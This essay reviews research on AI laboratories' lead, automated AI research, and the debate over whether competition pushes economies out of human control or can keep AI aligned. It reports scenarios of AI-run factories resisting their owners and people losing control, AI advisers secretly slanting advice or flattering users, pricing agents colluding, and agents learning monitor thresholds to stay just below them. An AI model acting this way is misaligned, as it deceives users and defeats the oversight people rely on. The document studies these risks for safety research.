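OpenAI used a larger team of agents for the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found a solution in 88 hours, proving that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

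These tasks differ too much to give a growth rate, but they show that a laboratory can assemble a very large team without buying agents from anyone else. It also has an advantage in managing that team, because it can impose a hierarchy on its own agents, whereas an open network has to negotiate one or do without. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, and do worse as long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. But many purchases in a market also involve a clear request and a clear result, as when the travel-expenses agent sends an invoice reader a page and gets back the figures. The finding therefore counts against loose networks of independent agents more than against the sale of tools.

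Mathematics may also suit large teams unusually well, because Lean can check an agent's work without anybody trusting the agent. Neither project started from nothing. The agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem were formalising known mathematics, since Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, and they used a language that Anthropic hadn't invented. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

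### AI that helps to build the next AI

If a laboratory's AI can do much of the research on its successor, the laboratory could pull further ahead of those who only build on its models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

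A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

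OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks. Some of them complained about "AI slop" and said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

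It is harder to tell how much this speeds up progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other laboratories' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't really check the conclusion.

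*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a more sceptical reading. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have been getting the same one-off benefit from reasoning models a year later, in which case automated research would explain much less of its speedup.

There is a similar dispute about pretraining. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

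That could be a sign of AI speeding up research, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. This seems plausible, since *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. On either explanation, the improvement happened inside OpenAI, but automated research could keep widening the gap, whereas a backlog can be cleared only once.

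Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what a laboratory does to a model after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success.

Outside developers usually have to build with weaker models than the laboratories use, because the laboratories keep their newest models private for a time. Outside developers also have far less computing power. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the difference at about 10,000 times, though this is a rough remark and not a measurement.

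### The price of the frontier

Few organisations can afford to compete at the frontier. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026). Together that is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The bookkeeping firm can afford to fine-tune a model for invoices, but not to build a frontier model of its own.

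These sums are a better guide to who can afford data centres than to who designs models. Amazon and Microsoft rent out much of their computing power, including to laboratories they don't control. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. It can meet those commitments only if customers and investors keep paying. If enough customers settled for a cheaper open-weight model that was some months behind, a laboratory might struggle to pay for its next frontier model.

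### What the laboratories don't control

Laboratories need other companies' chips and training data as well as outside money. OpenAI describes computing power as a limit on its research. But a supplier can be indispensable without shaping what a model can do. NVIDIA could hold up a laboratory's work by delaying a delivery, but it sells similar chips to the laboratory's rivals and doesn't decide what any of their models learn.

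Open-source code is closer to a real contribution to capability. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, later used it. The one-scale argument assumes that laboratories quickly absorb good ideas from elsewhere. Outsiders who supply those ideas help create the capability, even if it all ends up inside one model.

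Several competing laboratories also do not act as a single designer. On nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI sped up in 2024 and led for a while, and then Anthropic overtook it. Each company can test its own model, but none decides what the others release or how all the models together affect the economy.

The fishing example shows why having fewer owners might not be enough. Suppose three companies each own a third of the fleet, instead of twenty people owning a boat each. Catching an extra tonne of fish now still reduces the fleet's later catch by two tonnes, and the company that catches it bears a third of that loss. It gains a third of a tonne overall, so each company still has a reason to overfish, although a weaker one than the twenty owners had.

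Three companies should find it easier to reach an agreement than the 9,700 organisations in the AI supply chain. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic within weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's loss curve but argued that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

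## The case that competition alone could carry the system out of human control

Rivals can overtake a laboratory that slows down alone, which is one reason to discuss common limits. Some writers think this kind of pressure could take the whole economy out of human control, even if every developer meant well. On their view, the number of developers matters less than one might expect, because a few laboratories would face competition just as thousands of firms would.

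### A walk to a restaurant

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) starts with a group of people walking to a restaurant. Whoever is in front picks the route, and people change places along the way. If one of them gets distracted, the rest keep walking and the straggler hurries to catch up. The group reaches the restaurant regardless of who leads or who falls behind.

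An agent-agnostic process tends toward the same result whichever people, companies or AI systems carry out its steps. Critch calls such a process robust if it also continues when somebody interferes with one participant. For example, when a group is going out to eat, it can even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member to leave.

A robust process usually has some feedback that corrects departures from its course. On the walk, that feedback is the straggler's wish to eat with friends. In an economy, Critch thinks, it is competitive pressure to produce. Suppose a freight company insists that a person approve every contract, which takes a day, while its rivals' software agrees terms in a minute. The company loses customers, so it either drops the rule or shrinks. Either way, software ends up approving a larger share of the industry's contracts,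 though perhaps nobody intended that.

### The production web

Critch illustrates the idea with a story in which competition gradually removes people from the economy. Technology companies start selling software that studies a business's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can also direct staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robot-made goods. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from the companies outside it. One company in the web adapts the software to do engineering, and within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who retire on generous terms.

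The companies then switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace the transactions. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to convince a court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are working against their long-term interests, the factories are well defended and everybody depends on them. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

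In another version, software replaces the engineers first and the managers later. In a third, banks automate and keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments see no way to do it without a civil war. In a faster version, automated organisations broker deals for a new digital currency, and most of the same events happen in little more than a year.

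Each version moves toward more automation and less human control. If Critch is right, making one company's AI safe won't change much, because another company will take over its part in the process. Putting a person in charge of a step may not help either. In a related story, two countries threaten each other with total destruction, and a faulty warning system starts a war. The outcome is the same whether the system launches the weapons itself or an officer, as instructed, launches them on its advice.

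Critch still values work on individual AI systems and sees it as complementary to reducing competitive pressure. Some agent-agnostic processes, such as markets for regulatory services, could also protect people.

The different versions are weaker evidence than they may look. One person wrote them all, and they show that he can imagine several routes to the same ending. They also all assume that the more efficient arrangement always wins. A later reviewer objected beneath the post that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Critch also cites policy research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards and that its effects differ between industries. The freight company might even charge more for human approval if its customers valued it.

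### An economy that serves nobody

Five years earlier, Scott Alexander had described a similar future in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. The post starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars and drives her child to football.

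The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, and each replacement raises its profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy no longer benefits anyone, though it still grows, builds mines and railways, and perhaps reaches other planets.

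It is hard to see how an economy would come to run entirely without humans. Alexander imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever without a human customer. But somebody would have to pay to set up this loop, and people have no reason to want one. The earliest companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and so on. The chain of ownership should also end with human shareholders.

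Alexander therefore thought that people would drop out only by accident. For example, two pricing programs once reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. Small errors might also build up along a supply chain. If each company serves the next one 99% as well as it should, and the losses multiply, only about 37% of the original purpose survives after a hundred companies. That calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, but real customers do, for example by returning bad batteries.

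Alexander didn't expect this future. He thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build a whole economy around such systems. The ascended economy was his guess about what would happen if AI improved without a sudden jump.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the blame on the aims of the economy. It argues that developing AGI in an economy whose goal is endless growth would amount to training the AI to pursue growth. But a model need not take on the goal of the economy in which it is developed. A company can earn money from an AI that answers customers' questions without training it to pursue economic growth. Still, the argument does explain why a company might keep expanding its use of AI long after most people had what they needed.

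### Where does the aligned firm go wrong?

In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked at which step the companies' owners lose. An AI that really serves a company's shareholders, he argued, will still automate everything, trade with other automated companies and reinvest most of the income. But the shareholders will still own the factories and can decide what to do with the proceeds. If drinking water runs short, the AI will work as hard to secure it for them as it does to secure electricity for the machines. It can also warn the board that the whole industry is heading for disaster. Christiano concluded that the AIs in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, made much the same objection.

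Critch replied with an account of how a board might give up control. At first the board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct decisions the board doesn't like. These meetings slow the company down, and competitors hold fewer of them, so the board tells the AI to carry on alone. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but it does as the board asks. Every board would prefer that all the companies kept their meetings, but they fail to agree on this, partly because competition law makes it difficult. Critch therefore saw the problem as a failure of bargaining between owners, and treated alignment as a matter of degree.

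Christiano didn't accept that this AI was aligned. An assistant that keeps its employer happy from day to day while drifting away from what the employer really wants is a standard example of the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve.

Some of this disagreement is about words, but there is also a factual question of whether an AI can act faithfully for years without correction. If it can, the board loses nothing by cancelling the meetings. If it always needs correction, and correction takes time, companies that do less of it gain a competitive advantage. A third commenter suspected that Critch expected the meetings to stay fairly easy but become too slow to be competitive, whereas Christiano expected them to become much harder as AI grew more capable.

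In the fishing example, the owners end up poorer even though every skipper obeys, but they can still dismiss their skippers or agree on a catch limit next year. They would lose control only if they couldn't act once they saw the damage. In the production web, this happens because the factories are well defended and people can't live without them. Dependence could explain some of this loss of control. But a factory that defends itself against its own shareholders isn't serving them, so Christiano's objection applies again.

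### How much it costs to look after people

Christiano also thought that competition would take a very long time to push out owners who spent money on human welfare. He considered an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of income and one owner reinvests 95%, spending the rest on people. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

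A simple model gives an even smaller loss. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the generous owner's wealth grows by a factor of

10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900.

The owner's share falls by about 31%, but the owner still becomes thousands of times richer. This result depends heavily on the cost of looking after people. An owner who could reinvest only 50% would become about 105 times richer and keep roughly 1% of the original share.

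Critch agreed that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but expected ruthlessness to bring a larger advantage early on. Suppose two countries both want to preserve human values, but a group within one of them cares only about efficiency. The group's companies grow a little faster, though not by enough to alarm their government. The other country eventually feels threatened and encourages similar companies of its own. Christiano asked why the ruthless group would get ahead, since people who care about human welfare can also invest now and spend later. Critch answered that these people would often do so by copying ruthless companies or investing in them. His answer explains how such companies might spread once they were ahead, but not why they would get ahead in the first place.

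Another commenter pointed out that a handful of powers produce a large share of the world's output, and that their governments are willing to regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that an unrestrained race could kill everyone, including the leaders. So the production web scenario requires governments to fail as well as companies. Critch thought this quite possible. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct this century because two or more cultures gradually gave up control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system.

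Critch's position holds only if human control slows AI systems enough to matter, and if owners and governments can't agree to accept that slowdown together before it is too late. Christiano's holds only if AI systems remain faithful without frequent correction, looking after people stays cheap, and owners keep their property. He didn't assume that anyone would succeed in making AI faithful. He thought commercial incentives might well produce AI that only appeared to do a good job, so the two could agree that the story was plausible but disagree about which failure was responsible and what researchers should work on.

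### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens to everyone, including people who own no part of an AI company. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and most rulers need at least some consent from the population. An employer needs workers, who can strike or leave. These needs have lasted so long that people can easily overlook how much protection they provide.

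Automation weakens people's influence over companies, governments and culture. Companies replace workers with machines because machines are cheaper, so less of the economy's income goes to wages, and companies have less reason to make things that wage earners want. The government collects more of its revenue from the owners of AI and less from workers, and automating its offices and police forces makes it less dependent on people's cooperation. AI also produces more of the news, entertainment and conversation through which people form their opinions. People may still be able to vote, but they have less leverage over a government that ignores the result.

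These changes can reinforce one another. Rich AI companies can lobby for rules that allow more automation, and a government that depends on their taxes will hesitate to restrict them. Each step may also look sensible to the person who takes it, since a finance minister who refuses the revenue, for example, might have to close hospitals.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income from oil or other natural resources and so have less need to tax their citizens or bargain with them. The comparison is helpful but doesn't settle much. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Rich countries also pay pensions to millions of people whose labour nobody needs any longer. But pensioners vote alongside workers the state still depends on, and no country has yet tried to do without human labour.

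This argument answers Christiano's question differently, because at first the owners may not lose at all. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. A small group of owners ruling everyone else would be a disaster, but people would still be in control, whereas in the production web's ending the owners lose control too.

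One proposed remedy is to give everybody an AI that faithfully represents their interests. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt this would be enough, because people with excellent advice can still fail to act together. Governments have had good scientific advice on climate change for decades and have done too little. Critics reply that leaders facing their own deaths would act more as they have with nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. But a nuclear launch is sudden and obvious, whereas people might lose influence over twenty years without any particular day on which to resist.

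Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that could stop it. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence can organise, strike, change governments or refuse to use the technology. They may do this before the harm arrives, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can empty it while it is still solvent. This is a good objection to any account in which nobody resists, but it applies less well to the third version of the production web, where people object too late. Jedlička also concludes that more futures are possible than these scenarios allow for, but this does not establish that resistance would succeed.

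### What to look for

A good test of the pessimists' case is whether companies reduce human oversight before they have good evidence that it is unnecessary. More automation alone would not support their case, because Christiano also expects faithful AI to take over most work. Researchers could record how often people review AI decisions, and compare industries with fierce competition to those with weak competition. They could also privately ask boards whether they would restore the reviews if their competitors did the same. If many said yes, that would be close to the bargaining failure Critch described.

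The claim that it doesn't matter who takes part can be tested by looking at what happens when one company withdraws a risky product or one country restricts it. If others usually supply the same thing within a few months, an agent-agnostic process may be at work. If the product stays off the market, individual decisions matter more than Critch suggests. A delay of several years would be an intermediate result, since it could give governments time to agree.

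The useful measure of an ascended economy is how much income ultimately reaches people. Sales between automated companies are weak evidence of one, because companies have always sold steel and machinery to one another. The circular payments that make up most of x402's traffic aren't a sign of one either, since they can inflate apparent demand.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP, which is about 60% in the United States. A large and lasting fall would suggest that workers were losing bargaining power. They also suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how many major company decisions AI systems make, and whether people can still understand the laws that AI helps to write. If wages fell but governments shared the gains generously and kept responding to voters, that would count against the argument that people's political influence will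 decline along with the need for their work.

Oversight and wages might hold up for years because some essential tasks still require people, then fall quickly once AI can do those tasks too. Good figures on both today would therefore be weak evidence against the danger. Anyone who believes in the danger should be able to say in advance how long the figures would have to stay good to change their mind.

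## The case that competition under good rules can keep the system aligned

The boards in Critch's story would all prefer to keep supervising their companies, but they never agree to do so. The twenty boat owners likewise fail to agree on their catch. A more hopeful view is that competition does harm mainly where an agreement or a rule is missing, and does a lot of good once one is in place. Supporters of this view differ over how much has to change. Some expect AI agents to negotiate most of the missing agreements, while others want to design the market before agents do much trading in it.

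### Bargaining that costs almost nothing

When one boat lands an extra tonne, its owner gains 0.9 tonnes and the other nineteen owners lose 1.9 tonnes between them. If the nineteen paid that owner 1.4 tonnes not to catch it, both sides would be half a tonne better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people would make such deals without any regulation if bargaining were cheap. But somebody has to find the owners, settle a price and check the catches. If that costs more than a tonne of fish, the deal isn't worth making.

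In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier expects AI agents to remove most of this cost. Everyone would have a personal agent that has detailed information about their preferences and can negotiate with millions of other agents. Suppose a diesel lorry wants to use a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent quotes a price for entry, and the lorry's agent compares it with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest route to hospital, the residents' agents drop their price to zero or even pay her to go through. A traffic ban would treat both journeys alike. Agents could also help people who have little bargaining power on their own. For example, the agents of 10,000 residents could quickly form a coalition and name one price for a factory's extra pollution.

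Some people will ask for far too much money. Suppose a developer would gain $150,000 from a building, and the three neighbours would accept it for $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000. Krier suggests that each neighbour privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and that software then makes the developer a single offer at a common price. Exaggerating would supposedly be pointless, because it could only prevent the deal.

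That doesn't quite work if everyone has to agree. The common price has to satisfy the most reluctant neighbour, so the developer would owe three times $60,000, or $180,000, and would give up the project even though $90,000 could have compensated everybody. Because that neighbour sets the price, they can still gain by exaggerating when the developer has money to spare. Krier also suggests other remedies, such as a regular tax on whatever price an owner claims, or a rule that people who block a project must compensate those who would have benefited. These might well help, but they need an authority that can make owners pay.

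A reader of the essay added that some friction is useful. When a job application took an evening to write, it showed that the applicant was keen. AI can now produce hundreds of tailored applications, so employers find it harder to tell who wants the job.

### What bargaining needs from the state

Krier's proposal still needs government. If the lorry company refuses to pay the fee, a court has to make it pay. The state also has to maintain property, contract and criminal law, as well as constitutional rights. It has to forbid some acts outright, such as releasing a deadly pathogen, because nobody can bargain with a person who intends to do that.

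Voters would have to decide who starts with which rights. If residents have a right to clean air, the lorry's owner pays them, and if lorries have a right to use the street, the residents pay the owner. The choice also affects which deals people make, because a poor farmer might sell the right to pollute the farm's water cheaply when the family needs cash that week, whereas a rich one would refuse. Krier therefore wants some community decisions to give everyone an equal vote regardless of wealth, and wants public money to provide agents for people who can't afford one.

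An agent that is free to use may still be less capable than a paid one. Tomašev and colleagues, in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They suggest giving everyone the same budget in a special currency, which their agents could use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The auction would be fair, in one sense, if nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. But a better agent could bid more cleverly with the same budget, and people without agents would be left out.

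Easier bargaining also makes it easier to strike deals that harm others. Tomašev and colleagues note in *Distributional AGI Safety* that research has found pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching one another. The twenty owners' agents might agree on a sensible catch limit in seconds, then agree just as quickly on a much lower one that doubles the price of fish. In principle the customers' agents could join the negotiation, but the owners have no reason to invite them unless the law requires it.

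A deeper problem with relying on the state is that a government has less reason to protect its citizens' rights when it depends less on their work and taxes, as in the scenario *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Krier acknowledges that no outside court can hold a sovereign to its promises, and hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage abuses. They probably would, but only while voters, judges or officials could still act on the findings.

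### Whether competition can make an agent loyal

This bargaining goes wrong if the agents secretly favour the companies that make them. Krier expects competition to deal with disloyal agents, because users will abandon them once switching is very easy. That seems optimistic, because an agent that has spent five years learning somebody's habits is hard to replace, and its user may never notice that the advice is slanted.

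Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that competition can help even when every company's AI is disloyal. In their model, companies first commit to how their AIs will behave. A user then consults the AIs and chooses an action, and the companies care about that choice. Each party's utility is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it likes an outcome. The important condition is that some weighted mix of the companies' utilities stays close to the user's:

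|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state of the world y. Here U₁ to Uₖ are the companies' utilities and u is the user's. The weights w can't be negative and add up to 1, c is any constant, and ε is the largest error in the mix.

Suppose two drug makers offer AIs to a doctor. Each company values patients' health exactly as the doctor does, but gets an extra 0.2 utility whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug. The average of their utilities adds 0.1 to both drugs. Subtracting 0.1 gives the doctor's own utility, so the biases cancel and ε is zero.

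But the doctor may also prescribe nothing. The equal mix adds 0.1 to each drug and nothing to this third option, so no constant can correct all three. The best constant to subtract is 0.05, which leaves both drugs 0.05 too high and the third option 0.05 too low. So ε is 0.05, because the companies still share a bias towards prescribing. Collina and colleagues use a similar medical example and conclude that the biases cancel if all the relevant drug makers take part. That is true of the choice between drugs but not of the choice whether to prescribe one, because no manufacturer profits when a patient goes untreated.

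The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the doctor tries all the AIs, picks the most useful one, and still does more than 2ε worse than with a perfectly loyal AI. Any company could then win the doctor over by offering the loyal AI. If none wants to, each company's utility must be at least as high under the present outcome as under the loyal one, and the same must hold for any weighted mix of their utilities. But one such mix matches the doctor's utility to within ε for both outcomes, so the doctor can't be losing more than 2ε. In the three-option example, that guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.1. The doctor may lose less, since each company would be happy to reveal that a patient doesn't need its rival's drug.

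This result covers a user who settles on one AI. It applies to every Nash equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing its AI while the others keep theirs unchanged. A second result gives the same 2ε limit for a user who consults all the AIs before each decision, provided a single loyal AI could have shown the user the best action.

The third main result covers a less calculating user, who reports honest beliefs during the conversation and chooses better options more often, but not always the best one. It also assumes, roughly, that what the user knows and what the AIs know overlap. The user may then lose up to 2ε, plus one amount for imperfect estimates and another for imperfect choices. The bound on these extra losses is very weak in practice. With three options, it takes more than 10²⁴ rounds of conversation to guarantee that they stay below 0.25. This is a worst case, and real conversations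 might do far better, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

### How well the biases cancel

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of AIs match a person more closely than any single AI does. They compared 100 AIs with a simulated human on 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The best weighted mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single AI. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, it had about 75% less. A simple average of the AIs did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single AI.

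The ETHICS result is the less convincing of the two because its "human" was a language model told to act as an ordinary person, and the AIs were the same model with reworded instructions. The film ratings came from real people, as did the answers in a third test, which used American opinion polls and nine language models. In that test too, the best mixture consistently came closer to individual respondents than the best single model did.

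These results on average error are encouraging, but the theorem's condition limits the largest error. An AI with a low average error could still be dangerous on one question in a thousand. Collina and colleagues show that the condition needs to hold only for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or with a loyal AI. This weakens the requirement, but nobody knows in advance which outcomes those are. In their simulations of markets with up to six AIs, the user never did worse than the theorem predicted, and in most cases adding a second AI significantly improved the user's result.

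Competition does much less when companies share a bias completely. Suppose both drug makers gain an extra 0.2 from any prescription, including a rival's, perhaps because they both sell ingredients to the whole industry. The doctor usually prescribes something, but one kind of patient would be 0.15 better off with no prescription. A company that said so would gain 0.15 from the patient's better health and lose 0.2 from the missing prescription, so both keep quiet. Ten more companies with the same interest would also keep quiet, but one insurer that loses money on every prescription could change the result.

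The variety of interests therefore matters more than the number of companies. The three companies that supply the models for nearly all prominent agents earn more when people use AI more. It is hard to think of a major AI company that would profit from advising people to use less of it. Different companies' models can also make the same mistakes if they train on much the same data. Cosmos Institute describes a similar problem in crowds, which judge badly when people copy others against their own better judgment.

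The proof also holds only if users can recognise good advice. If the doctor prefers a confident, flattering AI, the company with the loyal AI may not win the doctor over, and the argument fails. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes users draw the right conclusions from whatever they learn.

### More users, and people who aren't users

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users who want different things. A similar guarantee holds for every user if companies can offer each one a different AI, but it can fail badly if they have to offer everyone the same one.

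For example, suppose a company gains 1/3 if Ann learns some fact and 2/3 if Bob stays ignorant and does nothing. A second company has the same preferences with Ann and Bob swapped. With separate AIs, the first company tells Ann and the second tells Bob. With a shared AI, a company that tells one user tells both and gets 1/3, but it gets 2/3 by staying silent. Both companies therefore stay silent, and neither user learns the fact. A shared AI that serves all its users well can also stop doing so when a new user joins.

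Collina and colleagues treat open-weight models as shared in this sense, because everyone downloads the same one. People who use open-weight models might therefore get less protection from competition than people with personal accounts at a large laboratory. This depends on what they do with the model, since anyone who fine-tunes it has their own version, which the original company no longer controls. Personal accounts also give a company the information it would need to manipulate each user separately, and the theorem rules out such manipulation only if its conditions hold.

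In both papers, a user's utility depends on the user's own action and the state of the world, but not on what others do, so no one's action can harm anyone else. But twenty boat owners with perfectly loyal advisers would still overfish the bay. So the theorem is about component alignment, and system alignment needs something else, such as Krier's bargaining or a rule that makes people pay for the harm they do.

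### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade. In one example, two assistants try to book the same hotel room for their users. One lets the other have it in return for a payment, which it can later spend on something its user wants more. Such economies can be planned or unplanned, and they differ in how easily money and trouble can pass between them and the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect an unplanned one with few barriers, in which a crash among the agents could quickly hurt people.

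A separate currency for agents could slow the damage if officials controlled how people exchanged it for ordinary money. But a market completely cut off from the human economy would be useless, because agents in it could never book a hotel room. No single party decides how strong the barriers between the two economies are, because if one bank refuses to exchange the agents' currency, another can take the business.

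Tomašev and colleagues, in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose four layers of protection for agent markets:

- Market rules would make harmful behaviour unprofitable or impossible.
- Each agent would have to meet minimum standards of safety, including a reliable way for authorised people to stop it.
- Automated systems and trained people would watch the market for trouble.
- Regulation would provide legal liability, insurance and international standards.

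If each of the four layers missed one dangerous event in ten, and the misses were independent, all four would miss one in 10,000. The misses would probably not be independent, especially if the same kind of AI model ran the agents, evaluated their work and monitored the market, because one trick might then fool several layers at once.

The market rules include a fee for redundant information. If one of many agents sharing a database fills it with near-copies of existing entries, everyone else's searches become slower and less accurate. The database's operator could compare each new entry with the existing ones and charge a lot for an entry that is 95% redundant, but very little for something new that others can verify. This is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an action does to others. In the bay, a tax of 1.9 tonnes on each extra tonne would turn the owner's gain of 0.9 into a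 loss of 1. Redundancy is sometimes valuable, though. Twenty agents who separately report the same fault in a medical device are adding evidence, even if they all write the same sentence.

An agent would also have to put down a deposit before taking on a high-stakes job. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or to an insurance fund. The deposit deters cheating only if its size times the chance of getting caught exceeds what the agent's owner could gain. If cheating pays $1,000 and the overseer catches one cheat in ten, the deposit has to be more than $10,000. A large company can easily leave that much in an account for every job, but the four-person bookkeeping firm probably can't.

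Deposits work badly if a cheat can return under another name. Each agent would therefore have an unforgeable identifier, which a central register would link to its owner's verified legal identity. Any agents that agent created would be linked to the same owner. A court could then start with the owner, but it would still have to decide who should pay when many parties contributed to the harm.

Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when something looked wrong, such as a sudden jump in transactions or one group taking most of the computing power. They might start by limiting how often a few agents can act and would, as a last resort, halt everything inessential until investigators understood the problem. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn any fixed threshold and stay just below it, so they want some triggers to be secret and change over time. Honest firms would then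 have to accept occasional unpredictable stoppages.

Overseers could also watch for groups of agents that keep working together and suddenly become much better at solving problems, particularly if they are also gathering resources. They could isolate such a group and limit its computing power while they investigated. These groups would be hard to find because agents can copy themselves, delete themselves and work through newly created helpers. A group might last for months even if none of its original members did. An ordinary company's successful team of agents might look much the same from outside, so investigators would also need to know what the group was trying to do.

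Agents would act too fast for people to check everything they do. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that automated overseers flag suspicious behaviour and that a second automated system freeze accounts and collect evidence. Human experts would decide only the hardest or most serious cases.

### When safety costs more

Safety checks take time and computing power, so a safer agent may lose customers to a careless one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safe agents charge higher prices. Whether that works depends on who is harmed when something goes wrong.

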